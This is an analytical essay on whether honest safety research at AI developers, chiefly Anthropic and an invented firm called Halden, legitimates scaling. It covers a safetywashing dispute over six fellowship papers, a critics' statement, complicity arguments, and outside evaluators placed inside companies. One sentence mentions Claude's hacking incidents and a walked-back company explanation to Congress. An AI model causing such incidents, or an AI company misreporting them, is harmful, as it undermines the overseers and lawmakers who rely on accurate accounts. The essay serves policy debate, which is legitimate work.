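The lawmaker can learn almost nothing from the engineer's statement about how much legitimation occurred. She would say the same about her colleagues whether Halden's filter had won over every legislator or none. A lobbyist who had heard a member explain why they dropped the inspection bill would be a better witness, and so would a manager who had released a model because of the filter. Zarkesh and Carlsmith give this kind of evidence about their own decisions, since Anthropic's attitude to safety made both of them more willing to work there. But we can't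 tell from two recruits how many others felt the same way, or how much extra scaling resulted.

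## Why critics and defenders talk past each other

In arguments about safety-washing, defenders often show that a developer's researchers are sincere, and critics reply that they never doubted it. Both sides may be right and still fail to settle the argument, because they are answering different questions. This happened in a dispute about six research papers.

### Six papers from the Anthropic Fellows programme

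Anthropic runs a fellowship in which people spend some months on AI safety research under experienced mentors. On LessWrong, a critic complained that some of the resulting papers weren't really about safety. One defender didn't contest this directly, but wrote that the ratio still seemed good even if about one project in six had turned out not to be safety research and another was dual-use, meaning useful for both safety and capabilities.

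The defender argued that research often turns into something other than what people planned, and that much safety research overlaps with capabilities research. If fellows spend months on a safety project and find something interesting that has little to do with safety, the defender thought they should still publish it, because otherwise their safety observations won't come out either. The defender estimated that investment in capabilities was about thirty times investment in safety, and would have felt differently in the middle of a ten-year pause on AI development.

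The thirty-to-one figure implies that if a sixth of all safety spending went to capabilities instead, capabilities spending would rise by only about 0.6%, while safety spending would fall by 17%. This helps the defender argue that mislabelled projects would hardly speed up AI progress, but it also means that they would do harm, mainly by reducing the amount of safety research.

Another commenter thought it "feels not great" to brand something as a safety programme if a sixth of its projects are about something else. Applicants would want to know this beforehand, the commenter said, because they might otherwise face an awkward decision about whether to refuse a project. The commenter thought that branding capabilities research as safety research was surely a central example of safetywashing, but later added that the researchers probably hadn't intended it and suggested the term "accidental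 safetywashing".

The defender answered with two definitions of safetywashing. Under the first, a company advertises safety because it wants good publicity, which produces fake research, no research, or safety-themed research by people who mostly don't care about catastrophic risk. The second definition came from the 2024 study of correlations between safety benchmarks and capability. The defender argued that the programme met neither definition, because at least four of the six papers, and arguably 5.25, were aimed at safety, the mentors cared about safety, and the dual-use paper was openly presented as capabilities work. The defender also argued that "accidental safetywashing" makes no sense, since the publicity definition requires intent.

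A critic replied, "You do not need conscious intent to do greenwashing!" The defender's own wording supports the critic, because the defender wrote that a company wants good publicity without saying that anyone sets out to deceive.

A second defender asked why critics didn't just call the papers "bad safety research", since "safetywashing" sounded like a personal attack on the researchers' motives. The critic pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and said anyone would be suspicious of researchers who worked on "cigarette safety" at a big tobacco company.

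The second defender knew several of the people behind the papers and thought the comparison with tobacco scientists failed, because those scientists didn't usually come from a community that had worried about cigarettes for years, or join teams full of colleagues from it. If people like that began to publish papers in favour of cigarettes, some might have been corrupted, but others might be wrong because they lived in a bubble. The critic doubted that most fellows had spent years in the safety community, and added that tobacco companies' statisticians had presumably also trained under honest professors, which hadn't protected them. But the defender had been talking about the supervisors, not the fellows.

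The critic used "safety-washing" to mean research skewed by a company's financial and reputational incentives, so that either mistakes in the research tend to favour the company or those incentives explain the work better than a neutral concern about risk would. The critic admitted that this is generally hard to judge. The second defender found out only late in the exchange that the critic had never meant deliberate deception, and wrote that the critic's meaning was "NOT what I thought people used the word safety washing to mean".

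### Intent and effect

The critic's definition concerns what shaped the research, not whether a company misleads anyone or whether its research makes people more accepting of scaling. The second defender's evidence about the researchers' characters, like the testimony of former employees, is more useful for telling whether the researchers were lying than whether incentives had skewed their judgement.

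Critics and defenders talk past each other partly because the word "safety-washing" implies blame. One commenter half-jokingly proposed "safetywishing" as a gentler term. Another objected that someone who provides cover for a tobacco company is morally responsible for doing so, even if they have convinced themselves that their behaviour is fine.

Another commenter thought blame was a bad way to change people's behavior. Suppose you bump into someone on a crowded train and squash their food without noticing. You would be baffled if a stranger announced that they were there to hold you accountable, but you would probably be sorry if they told you what you had done. This seems right for researchers who haven't considered how their work affects their employer's standing. As the commenter acknowledged, it works less well for people with a financial reason not to consider this.

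### One paper or a whole company

The defenders in the Fellows dispute judged the work paper by paper, while the critic judged the institution and said that safety research from a leading AI company deserves "a decent dose of suspicion". Six papers are too few for either approach. If we treat them as a random sample of the programme's work, finding one non-safety paper among the six is consistent with a true share of non-safety papers anywhere from under 1% to about 64%.

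The same mismatch comes up when people argue about what Anthropic says in public. Defenders can cite many statements in which its leaders say how worried they are. One critic replied that isolated alarming quotations don't settle anything, because Anthropic should be judged by whether its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, would give an uninformed person an adequate picture of the danger.

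Suppose Halden, the invented chatbot company, publishes a frank report that 5,000 people read and an advertisement calling its chatbot safe that five million people see. A defender could truthfully quote the report, and a critic the advertisement. Giving more weight to statements that more people see favours the critic, and it is a good way to look for deception by omission. But the weights have to reflect how much Halden promoted each statement, as the critic's wording implies, because a company doesn't control which of its statements newspapers repeat.

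### Who has to prove what

The second defender argued that deliberate safety-washing is a more complicated explanation than honest error, so it needs more evidence. Someone who put the chance of deliberate deception at 10% would have met much less resistance. The critic thought that words like "rude" and "personal attack" raise the standard of proof unfairly, and that people who can't routinely consider whether money is driving research at an AI company won't notice when it is.

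The defender is right that a researcher can't be more likely to be both wrong and lying than to be wrong. But if incentives skew research, the mistakes should tend to favour the company, a pattern that plain error wouldn't predict. Suppose independent reviewers found 20 doubtful choices in a developer's safety papers. If each choice were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that 15 or more would help it would be only about 2%.

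Nobody in the dispute had made such a count. Even if one showed a lean toward optimism, incentives might not be the cause. One commenter, who was thinking of applying to the fellowship, suspected that people willing to do short-term safety research mostly lack a detailed picture of the harder problem to come, so they don't notice when their work is counterproductive. Such people might make optimistic mistakes no matter who paid them.

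Companies also have claims to prove. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that outsiders had not seen the original date and so could not check the delay. The post accepted that the schedule had changed, because Anthropic's share filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

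It seems sensible to divide the burden of proof. Anthropic has the records, so it should support its claim to have slowed down, and a statement with legal consequences is better support than an essay. Anyone who says Anthropic delayed only to impress investors is making a claim about motive and should have some evidence for it. Tech Trenches noted that the shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but also that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

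### A world without Anthropic or a world with less scaling

Anthropic defends its existence by comparing itself with other developers. In the document that sets out Claude's values, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company calls its position "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

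Critics usually have a slower industry in mind. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that people in the AI industry who warn of disaster want everyone to accept the technology as inevitable, and so to move the discussion from "Should we?" to "How should we?". The essay allows that they may truly believe AI could kill everyone, so its accusation is almost purely one of legitimation. But it goes too far in claiming that these people overwhelmingly don't want AI development to slow down. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September 2026, though he wanted the whole industry to slow down together.

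Two people can even disagree about Anthropic's effect because they imagine different changes to history. In an argument about the company's early investors, one side said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start in most alternative histories. A critic replied that the company would have had a harder time starting up without safety-minded investors, especially if the wider safety community had also been less supportive.

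Another defender doubted that Anthropic would achieve much by stopping on its own. About ten years earlier, this commenter, then a machine-learning expert, had decided not to advance capabilities, and still found it very hard to say how much difference that had made. Some of the commenter's ideas had been years ahead of their time, but they might not have led to anything.

Testing whether safety research legitimates scaling requires a different comparison, between Anthropic as it is and an Anthropic with the same models, investors and sales but no safety research. The question is whether lawmakers, recruits and others would be less willing to let the second company scale. Even if a critic showed that the industry would be safer without Anthropic, or a defender showed that it would be worse, that would not establish whether the research provides cover.

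### How hard the problem is

Some disagreements about Anthropic would remain even if everyone agreed about its conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the company looks great if the problems of AI safety are difficult but solvable with its approaches. If the world mainly needs competent operations and people who care, he thinks Anthropic has some poor operations to fix, but that fixing them seems doable. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone.

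An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that if the problem is solvable, a careful company at the frontier cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 30%, but its presence speeds up the race and adds back 5 percentage points, for a net reduction of 5 points. If the problem is too hard for anyone to solve soon, the company's research doesn't help, and its presence raises the risk from 90% to 95%. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the problem is solvable should then expect the company to reduce risk by 2 points, while someone who thinks the chance is 30% should expect it to add 2 points, even if the two agree about everything the company has done.

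Anthropic clearly hopes that the problem is solvable. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis writes that the title is the first of five goals in the company's Public Benefit Report, although Hubinger had admitted a month earlier that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic's main harm is spreading the premature hope that superintelligence can be built safely, as long as Anthropic builds it. She thinks Anthropic may not be the most evil AI company but is the most insidious. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, grants that Anthropic's staff are sincere. He calls the problem "tractability washing", by which he means making the task of building superintelligence safely look more manageable than it is.

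This criticism doesn't fit either accusation neatly. If Anthropic says it can align superintelligence despite having good evidence that it can't, it is misleading people. But if it honestly says that it hopes to, and its research gives the impression that experts have the problem under control, the effect is closer to legitimation. Since nobody knows how hard the problem is, critics can't assume that the hope is false. Their stronger argument is that Anthropic hasn't earned the confidence people place in it.

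### Critics with opposite complaints

The essay *Anthropic and Dario's Dream* presents Anthropic as honest but harmful, so proof that every employee is sincere would not refute its argument. Other critics have different objections. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, spoke of a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself. She says in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company's policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm present systems can do, including ordinary chatbot errors.

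Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). She thought that talk of extinction is more comfortable for companies than talk of AI in warfare, where it already helps to kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had called for regulation for several years. That answers the suggestion that the company had taken up a new cause before selling shares, but it doesn't address whether the company was worried about the right dangers.

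David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic talks too much about danger. In May 2025 he called the loss of control over AI and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said the company was hyping them without evidence and had an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which plainly takes his side, traces his later criticism. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. By August 2026 he was calling Amodei's proposals a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers wait in line for a licence.

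According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Amodei replied to such criticism with a long statement saying that Anthropic's models weren't politically biased, and that the company was committed to American leadership in AI and supported start-ups. The statement addresses the harm that Sacks thought the company was doing to smaller competitors, but it can't show whether the company's warnings were exaggerated.

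Sacks accuses Anthropic of making AI look too dangerous, which is almost the reverse of the usual accusation. Coxon's account of his colleagues' private fears is evidence against the claim that they invent the danger, though they could still be mistaken about it. A rule can both benefit Anthropic and reduce risk, so a self-interested motive is not by itself a reason to reject it.

These differences support the early worry that "safety-washing" would become a term of attack. Khlaaf could use it against research on superintelligence, and someone who fears extinction could use it against research on chatbot errors. The second defender in the Fellows dispute thought it arrogant to suppose that a paper is so obviously bad that only warped motives could explain it. It is fair to criticize researchers for working on the wrong problem, but critics should have to argue for that claim, and calling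 the work "safety-washing" lets them avoid doing so.

### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that its signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Holly Elmore, the heads of several AI safety organisations, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The statement makes several kinds of accusation in only three sentences.

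| What the statement alleges | Kind of accusation | Evidence for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape control, yet races to build it first | Inconsistency; deception only if it tells different audiences different things | Its share filing told investors about both the danger and the commercial advantage |
| It uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public | Legitimation if the branding is accurate, deception if it misleads | Some employees say its attitude to safety attracted them |
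| It "quietly weakened" its safety pledges | Deception | It announced the February revision of its scaling policy openly, though some people had thought the pledge was firmer than it was |
| It lobbied for self-serving regulation | Deception if it privately opposed rules like those it publicly supported | The Center for AI Safety alleges this about bills in California and New York |
| It is not a safe AI company | A judgement about risk | The statement gives no test or threshold |
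| It is trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good" | An accusation about motive | It is compatible with sincere belief |

The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed it, made the accusation of inconsistency more strongly. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's leaders warn of human extinction in public, while "in private" they race ahead and boast about it to prospective investors. Mint reports, however, that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, in a public filing with the American securities regulator. The warning does contrast with the sales pitch, but the filing is poor evidence that the company kept the pitch from the public.

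Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the signatories all recognise the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This describes self-deception, so defenders can't refute it by proving that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But the statement is a complaint about branding that barely mentions research, so it doesn't show that good safety research has made anyone more accepting of scaling.

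The Center for AI Safety came closer to that claim six days later. Its newsletter *AISN #86* describes a "halo effect" that shields Anthropic from criticism, even among people who work on AI safety. It attributes this partly to the belief that Anthropic is the most responsible developer and partly to money. According to the newsletter, Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety organisations, so these organisations fear losing grants or career opportunities if they criticise the company. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

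If people keep quiet about scaling because they fear losing grants, that is a different problem from legitimation, because they haven't come to accept scaling, though outsiders may not be able to tell. The claim about funding comes from the center itself, and the number of safety organisations among the signatories shows that the fear doesn't silence everyone.

By late November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, but their number is weak evidence for any particular accusation. A person who wants AI to develop faster and a person who wants to stop it can both object to one company amassing power. Several signatories also founded or run AI businesses, so defenders could question their incentives just as critics question Anthropic's. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter makes accusations about the company's conduct and isn't a technical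 test of its models. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* criticises both sides, arguing that Anthropic and the campaigners against it want to take control of AI away from ordinary people.

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but it had answered related criticism after Jacob Coxon resigned in September. A spokesperson said then that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been transparent about AI's risks as well as its benefits, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If true, that is a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic makes deceptive safety claims, but not to the accusation that its real safety research gives cover to AI scaling.

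Anthropic's most detailed answer about lobbying came in October, when Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the leaked draft of its AI safety bill. thezvi quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong national standard. The draft left state laws on whistleblowers and child protection in place, and it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He also said the company would revise the wording on state law to better match its intentions.

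Zvi thought this was still unacceptable because the draft didn't contain a very strong national standard, and he was troubled that Anthropic would offer this as a starting point. Unlike much of the wider argument, this exchange is about one document, and both men are discussing whether its protections justify displacing state laws. Lawyers could compare the draft with those laws clause by clause without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere.

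### The Fellows dispute, restated

The argument about the six papers could be just as concrete. The commenter who first alleged safetywashing was thinking of an applicant who joins a safety programme and then has to decide whether to refuse a project that isn't about safety. The defender thought that research often drifts from its original plan. Both could try to find out whether the programme's description led applicants to expect more safety work than its mentors had planned.

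To find out, they would need the project plans from before the research began. People from both sides could agree on what counts as safety research, then sort the plans without knowing which papers came out of them. If nearly all the plans were for safety research, the description was fair and the occasional paper on something else came from a project that changed direction, though Anthropic might still warn applicants that this happens. If one plan in six had little to do with safety from the start, the description was misleading, whatever anyone intended, and a sentence on the application page would correct it.

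The sorting would not measure legitimation. Even if all six plans were for excellent safety research, the fellowship might still make people more comfortable with Anthropic training larger models. Testing that would require a randomised experiment on people, like the one proposed for Halden's filter.

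## What follows if sincere safety work still lends cover

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that an honest account of a developer's safety work makes lawmakers more willing to let the developer train larger models. The people doing the work would then know that it had an effect they didn't want, even though they meant well and nobody had lied.

Suppose an engineer named Ines works at Halden, an AI company, where she improves the virus filter and reports its failures accurately. She knows that Halden's lobbyists show her results to lawmakers when they argue against an inspection bill. If the bill fails and Halden trains a much more dangerous model, is Ines partly responsible? Should she have refused the job?

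### Foreseeing an effect without intending it

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who thought a person could kill an attacker in self-defence if they meant only to save their own life and used no more force than necessary. In a standard modern example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the first bombing is wrong, but the second may be permissible.

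Joseph Mangan's 1949 version of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. Ines clearly meets the first two, because building a filter is good in itself and she intends only its good effect. The third requires that the good effect not come about through the bad one. She meets this too, because the filter blocks dangerous requests even if no lawmaker hears of it. The fourth requires a serious enough reason to allow the harm. Whether she has one depends on how much danger the filter removes and how much extra scaling it causes, so she still needs the break-even calculation.

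The third condition is harder to meet for someone who joins a developer to keep a careful company in the lead. If Ines hopes her work will improve Halden's reputation and so help it stay ahead of reckless competitors, the added acceptance is part of her plan, and she can't call it a side effect. Amodei's "race to the top" has a similar structure. This is a problem only if the acceptance is harmful, and it may not be if the legitimation is warranted.

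Even when harm is truly a side effect, lack of intent isn't enough to justify it. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones can't excuse the death by saying they only meant to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee such harm must also accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep it small. Ines should ask whether she could provide the same protection while lending less cover to AI scaling, even if that would annoy her managers.

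The doctrine also depends on telling intended effects from unintended ones, and people do this less neutrally than they think. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. A critic who thinks scaling is reckless may therefore feel sure that a safety team exists to provide cover, and an admirer of the company may be too quick to call the cover unintended.

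### Whether Ines is complicit

Double effect fits best when one person causes both the good and the harm. Here Halden's managers would train the dangerous model, so complicity is more useful. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. On their account, people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims.

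*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, lists the factors that make someone more or less to blame. These are the main ones, applied to Ines.

| Factor | Ines's position |
|---|---|
| Voluntariness | High. She could work elsewhere |
| Knowledge | High. She knows how the lobbyists use her results and has read the arguments against scaling |
| Centrality | Low if another engineer would have built much the same filter, higher if her results are the lobbyists' best evidence |
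| Proximity | Low. Lobbyists, lawmakers and managers all act between her work and the new model |
| Reversibility | Mixed. She can publish a correction next week, but lawmakers may not revive a dead bill for years |
| Shared purpose | None, as long as she doesn't want Halden to scale |

The summary gives a formula for combining them:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S),

where R is the person's responsibility (voluntariness and knowledge), B is how bad the main wrong is, C is the person's contribution and S is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose R is 0.8, B is 0.9, C is 0.1 and S is 0. Ines's score is then 0.07. If she took a senior job and told lawmakers that the filter made inspections unnecessary, C might rise to 0.5 and her score to 0.36. If she instead kept her old job but came to want Halden to win the race, an S of 0.3 would raise her score to 0.31.

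Nobody can measure these quantities, so the scores only illustrate how the factors interact. The second half of the formula omits B, so a person who shared a harmless company's purpose would still get a positive score. The formula therefore makes sense only if people already agree that there is a wrong to be complicit in, and someone who thinks it is acceptable for Halden to train its model will deny that there is one.

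Blame here depends heavily on knowledge. A new colleague who had no reason to suspect that lobbyists were using the filter would have an R of zero and bear no blame. Critics who explain legitimation to safety researchers therefore change the researchers' moral position, even if they don't persuade anyone to leave.

Being complicit doesn't settle what someone should do. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity to commercial fertility clinics that promote "add-ons", extra treatments without good evidence that they work. It concludes that a doctor who offers these under clinic policy is complicit even without sharing the clinic's commercial aims. But the doctor is blameworthy only *pro tanto*, meaning that there is something to answer for. The final judgement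 depends on whether the doctor makes more than a token response, such as challenging the practice, playing a smaller part in it, or at least explaining that part openly while raising concerns.

Ines's filter works, unlike most of those add-ons, so aid workers may be a closer comparison. People in the refugee camps after the 1994 Rwandan genocide needed help, but the perpetrators were allowed to run the camps and used the refugees as human shields. *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) examines how far the organisations working there were complicit in this.

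Lepora and Goodin think that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation" (quoted in the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*). They still want people to admit that they are contributing to a wrong, rather than deny it because their intentions are pure. *Virtuous accomplices in international criminal law* similarly favours a defence of necessity for aid workers who risk prosecution for aiding and abetting. Under this defence, they could admit that they contributed to a wrong and argue that they were justified.

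If sincere safety work still lends cover to AI scaling, a developer's safety staff can't easily answer the charge of complicity by citing their sincerity, though they could have a strong defence if they can point to a good result.

### The case for refusing

Remmelt Ellen argues that the result is bad. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he gives four reasons for not doing such research at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind:

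- Safety researchers can't catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
- Safety methods help companies build products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them.
- Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues affect their judgement.
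- Looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

The first three reasons would apply even if nobody outside the company knew about its safety team. The fourth is legitimation, which leads Ellen to say he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join these companies, presumably because the public would find them less reassuring.

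80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, disagreed. It replied that working at such a company, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. A commenter then asked whether its recommendations gave the companies a halo effect, since it is known for wanting to do good. The question is fair, because an adviser that lists a job lends some of its reputation to the employer. The 80,000 Hours article on the subject urges enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm, but Ellen doubted that everyone who clicked on the job adverts had read it.

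Joe Rogero reached a similar conclusion in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025). When software engineers ask him whether they should work at one, he always says no. He thinks most safety work at these companies enables or excuses continued scaling without solving the hardest problems. He acknowledges that the companies have done important research, but expects them to use whatever they can of it to build stronger models.

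Rogero also doubts that an insider could raise the alarm in time. Companies may share the most important information only with senior staff, and a person can usually blow the whistle only once. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. These are good reasons not to take a job solely to blow the whistle. But insiders don't have to wait for one dramatic discovery. Coxon and Zarkesh both drew attention to ordinary decisions after they left. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher who was about to join a safety team also argued that people inside a frontier developer can learn how it really decides what to build and release.

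One reader called Rogero's argument fatalistic. If developers have even a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, the reader wrote, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another asked what that achievement might cost. Suppose that non-profit researchers would solve the problem 80% of the time if they had long enough, and that success by either group is enough. The overall chance of success is then

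0.2 + (0.8 × 0.8) = 84%.

The non-profits have an 80% chance of success, so the new employee's 0.01 percentage points would help only in the other 20% of cases and add 0.002 points overall. If the employee's work also speeds up the race and lowers the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 points, the gain disappears.

This is a good reminder to count both sides, but it assumes that the non-profits still get their chance after a company has failed. On Rogero's view, a company that builds superintelligence and fails to align it kills everyone. The non-profits would have to finish their work before that happens, which makes time more valuable and strengthens his case. But it also makes competent safety staff more important at whichever company gets there first, if they can make any difference at all. Rogero thinks one more researcher wouldn't make a difference, and much of the disagreement is about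 whether he is right.

### The case for stopping the research altogether

Another forum post goes further and argues that most safety research on current AI systems should stop, or be kept from developers. It says that today's models fail in ways people can see and manage, and that fixing these failures leaves only the ones nobody can understand or anticipate. It also says that the research saves developers money. Without it, they would progress somewhat more slowly and face public anger while the harm was still manageable.

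People would suffer from the failures, and the plan may not work. Visible failures lose customers, so companies would have good reason to fix them without help from safety researchers. The failures most likely to remain are those that nobody notices until it is too late.

A commenter made a different objection, based on the relative sizes of the two fields. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up progress there by at most about 10%. If they all stopped publishing and this made them half as productive, safety progress would fall by 50%. So the accidental help that safety research gives to capabilities would have to be very large to outweigh its benefits.

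That is a strong reply to the claim that safety research speeds up capabilities through its technical content, though RLHF shows that a few people's work can occasionally have a disproportionate effect. The reply has little bearing on legitimation, because a safety report's effect on a vote in a legislature does not depend on how many engineers work on capabilities.

The most general argument against safety work comes from *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, which assumes that AI will inevitably fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions are true, safety work makes things worse on average, just as better equipment would only harm a climber who was certain to fall, because she would fall from higher up.

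The argument depends heavily on its first assumption, that failure is inevitable. Suppose a failure would do 10 units of harm without safety measures and 30 with them, because the system would be more powerful. If failure is certain either way, the safety measures triple the harm. But if they cut the chance of failure to less than one in three, they reduce the expected harm. The paper discusses replies of this kind and concludes that its argument is surprisingly robust, but anyone who thinks safety research has a reasonable chance of preventing the disaster can reject that assumption.

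### Would anyone be safer if they left?

The best reply to all these arguments is to ask what would happen if the safety researchers weren't there. One of Ellen's commenters thought that if you turn down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it. The company would still have a safety team to show off, but it would lack an employee who might have influenced its other staff. On this view, refusing barely reduces the cover and makes the company slightly more dangerous.

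Ellen responded that this treats the choice as an individual one, and that a protest also achieves little if only one person turns up. He wanted career advisers and the wider safety community to act together and stop recommending these companies, so that the public would see they had withdrawn their endorsement. The survey experiment by Dreksler and colleagues provides some indirect evidence for his view, since support for an AI project fell sharply when people read that the company had no safeguards.

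A joint departure would reduce the cover far more than a single one, but it would also remove far more protection. Suppose Halden's next model carries a 30 in 1,000 chance of causing a deadly outbreak without the safety team's filter and 10 in 1,000 with it. The inspection bill would keep the model off the market until it was much safer, which would lower the chance to 2 in 1,000 either way. While the team stays, lawmakers are impressed and the bill has only a 20% chance of passing. The overall risk is

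(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 8.4 in 1,000.

If the whole team left and nobody replaced the filter, the public would be safer only if the bill's chance of passing rose from 20% to more than 77%, a larger increase than a resignation letter would be likely to cause.

If the filter were much weaker and lowered the risk only from 30 to 27 in 1,000, the bill's chance would have to rise to just 29%. The case for leaving is therefore strongest when the safety work reduces risk least and impresses people most. Ellen and Rogero think most safety work at frontier developers is like this, at least for superintelligence. A defender who thinks the work is effective has good reason to conclude the opposite.

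The figures apply only if nobody else would maintain the filter. Rogero doubts that a company needs its own alignment researchers to use alignment methods that outsiders have published. If he is right, a joint departure would reduce protection by less than estimated. It might also reduce the cover by less, because Halden could still advertise the outsiders' methods.

### Ways to do the work with less cover

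Ines has other choices besides carrying on as before and quitting. They affect different channels: technical enabling, risk compensation and legitimation.

| Option | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside the companies | The goodwill a developer gains by employing the researcher | Enabling and risk compensation, if developers use the published results | Less access to unreleased models and to the people who decide on releases |
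| Say publicly what a result doesn't show | Deception, and acceptance that comes from reading too much into the result | Acceptance by people who understand the result and admire it anyway | Low, apart from some friction with managers |
| Disclaim endorsement | Acceptance that comes from the researcher's good name | Everything else | Low, if the employer permits it |
| Stay only while the company keeps stated commitments | Any of the three, depending on the commitments | Whatever the commitments omit | The researcher must really be willing to leave |
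| Support binding limits as well | All three, if the limits become law | All three until then | Time, political conflict and a high chance of failure |

Researchers give up less by working outside AI companies than it once seemed, since very little published safety work has needed a frontier model. Working outside is a worse choice for someone like Ines, whose job is to protect a particular product. It also does little to prevent technical enabling, because a useful method helps Halden sell its chatbot wherever the inventor works.

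Ines could publish a short list of what her results don't show, such as how the filter performs against experts or whether Halden's model can break into computers. She could also say that working at Halden doesn't mean she approves of its plans, as Carlsmith did when he joined Anthropic. Both steps take so little effort that skipping them is hard to justify. But a lobbyist can cite her work without the caveats, and most people will never read them.

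Conditions work better when several people set them together and outsiders can check them. "Halden must behave responsibly" is too vague to check. Ines might instead say that she will stop working on the filter if Halden cites it in opposing outside inspections. Halden could replace her within weeks, but fifteen people who had signed the same statement would be much harder to replace. But carrying out the threat would leave the filter without the people who understand it. Halden might guess that conscientious people would never do this, and the more they care about the filter, the more likely Halden is to be right.

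If Ines supported binding limits, she could also use her research as evidence for them. She could tell lawmakers that she supports inspections because one dangerous request in three gets past the filter. The lobbyists could still cite her work, but the lawmakers would know that she disagreed with the lobbyists. Halden might forbid her from saying so, in which case she would learn something about how it values her work.

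### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed another safeguard, placing independent evaluators inside frontier developers, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. With access to a company's plans, the evaluators could check claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as Anthropic's statement in November that it had delayed a training run.

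There is less public evidence of what Anthropic has done than of what it has committed to do. In his November letter, Zarkesh praised its decision to admit outside evaluators, but he had left the company around the end of August, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he couldn't say from experience how the arrangement was working. The decision also doesn't show that the evaluators have started or can see what they need. The most convincing evidence would be a published finding that the company disliked.

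Evaluators' powers matter as much as their access. Evaluators who can only observe and publish would make deception much harder but would do less about risk compensation, since managers could still cite a good evaluation as a reason to release a stronger model. To prevent that, the evaluators would need the power to delay a release, or a regulator would have to act on their reports. Without either, they would have the same weakness as the external reviewers under Anthropic's scaling policy.

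### What critics owe

Critics who accuse a company of deception should identify a statement, the people it misled and the fact that makes it false or misleading. General complaints about branding don't meet this standard. The case against Anthropic's letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents comes close, because the letter had a known audience and the company later walked back its explanation.

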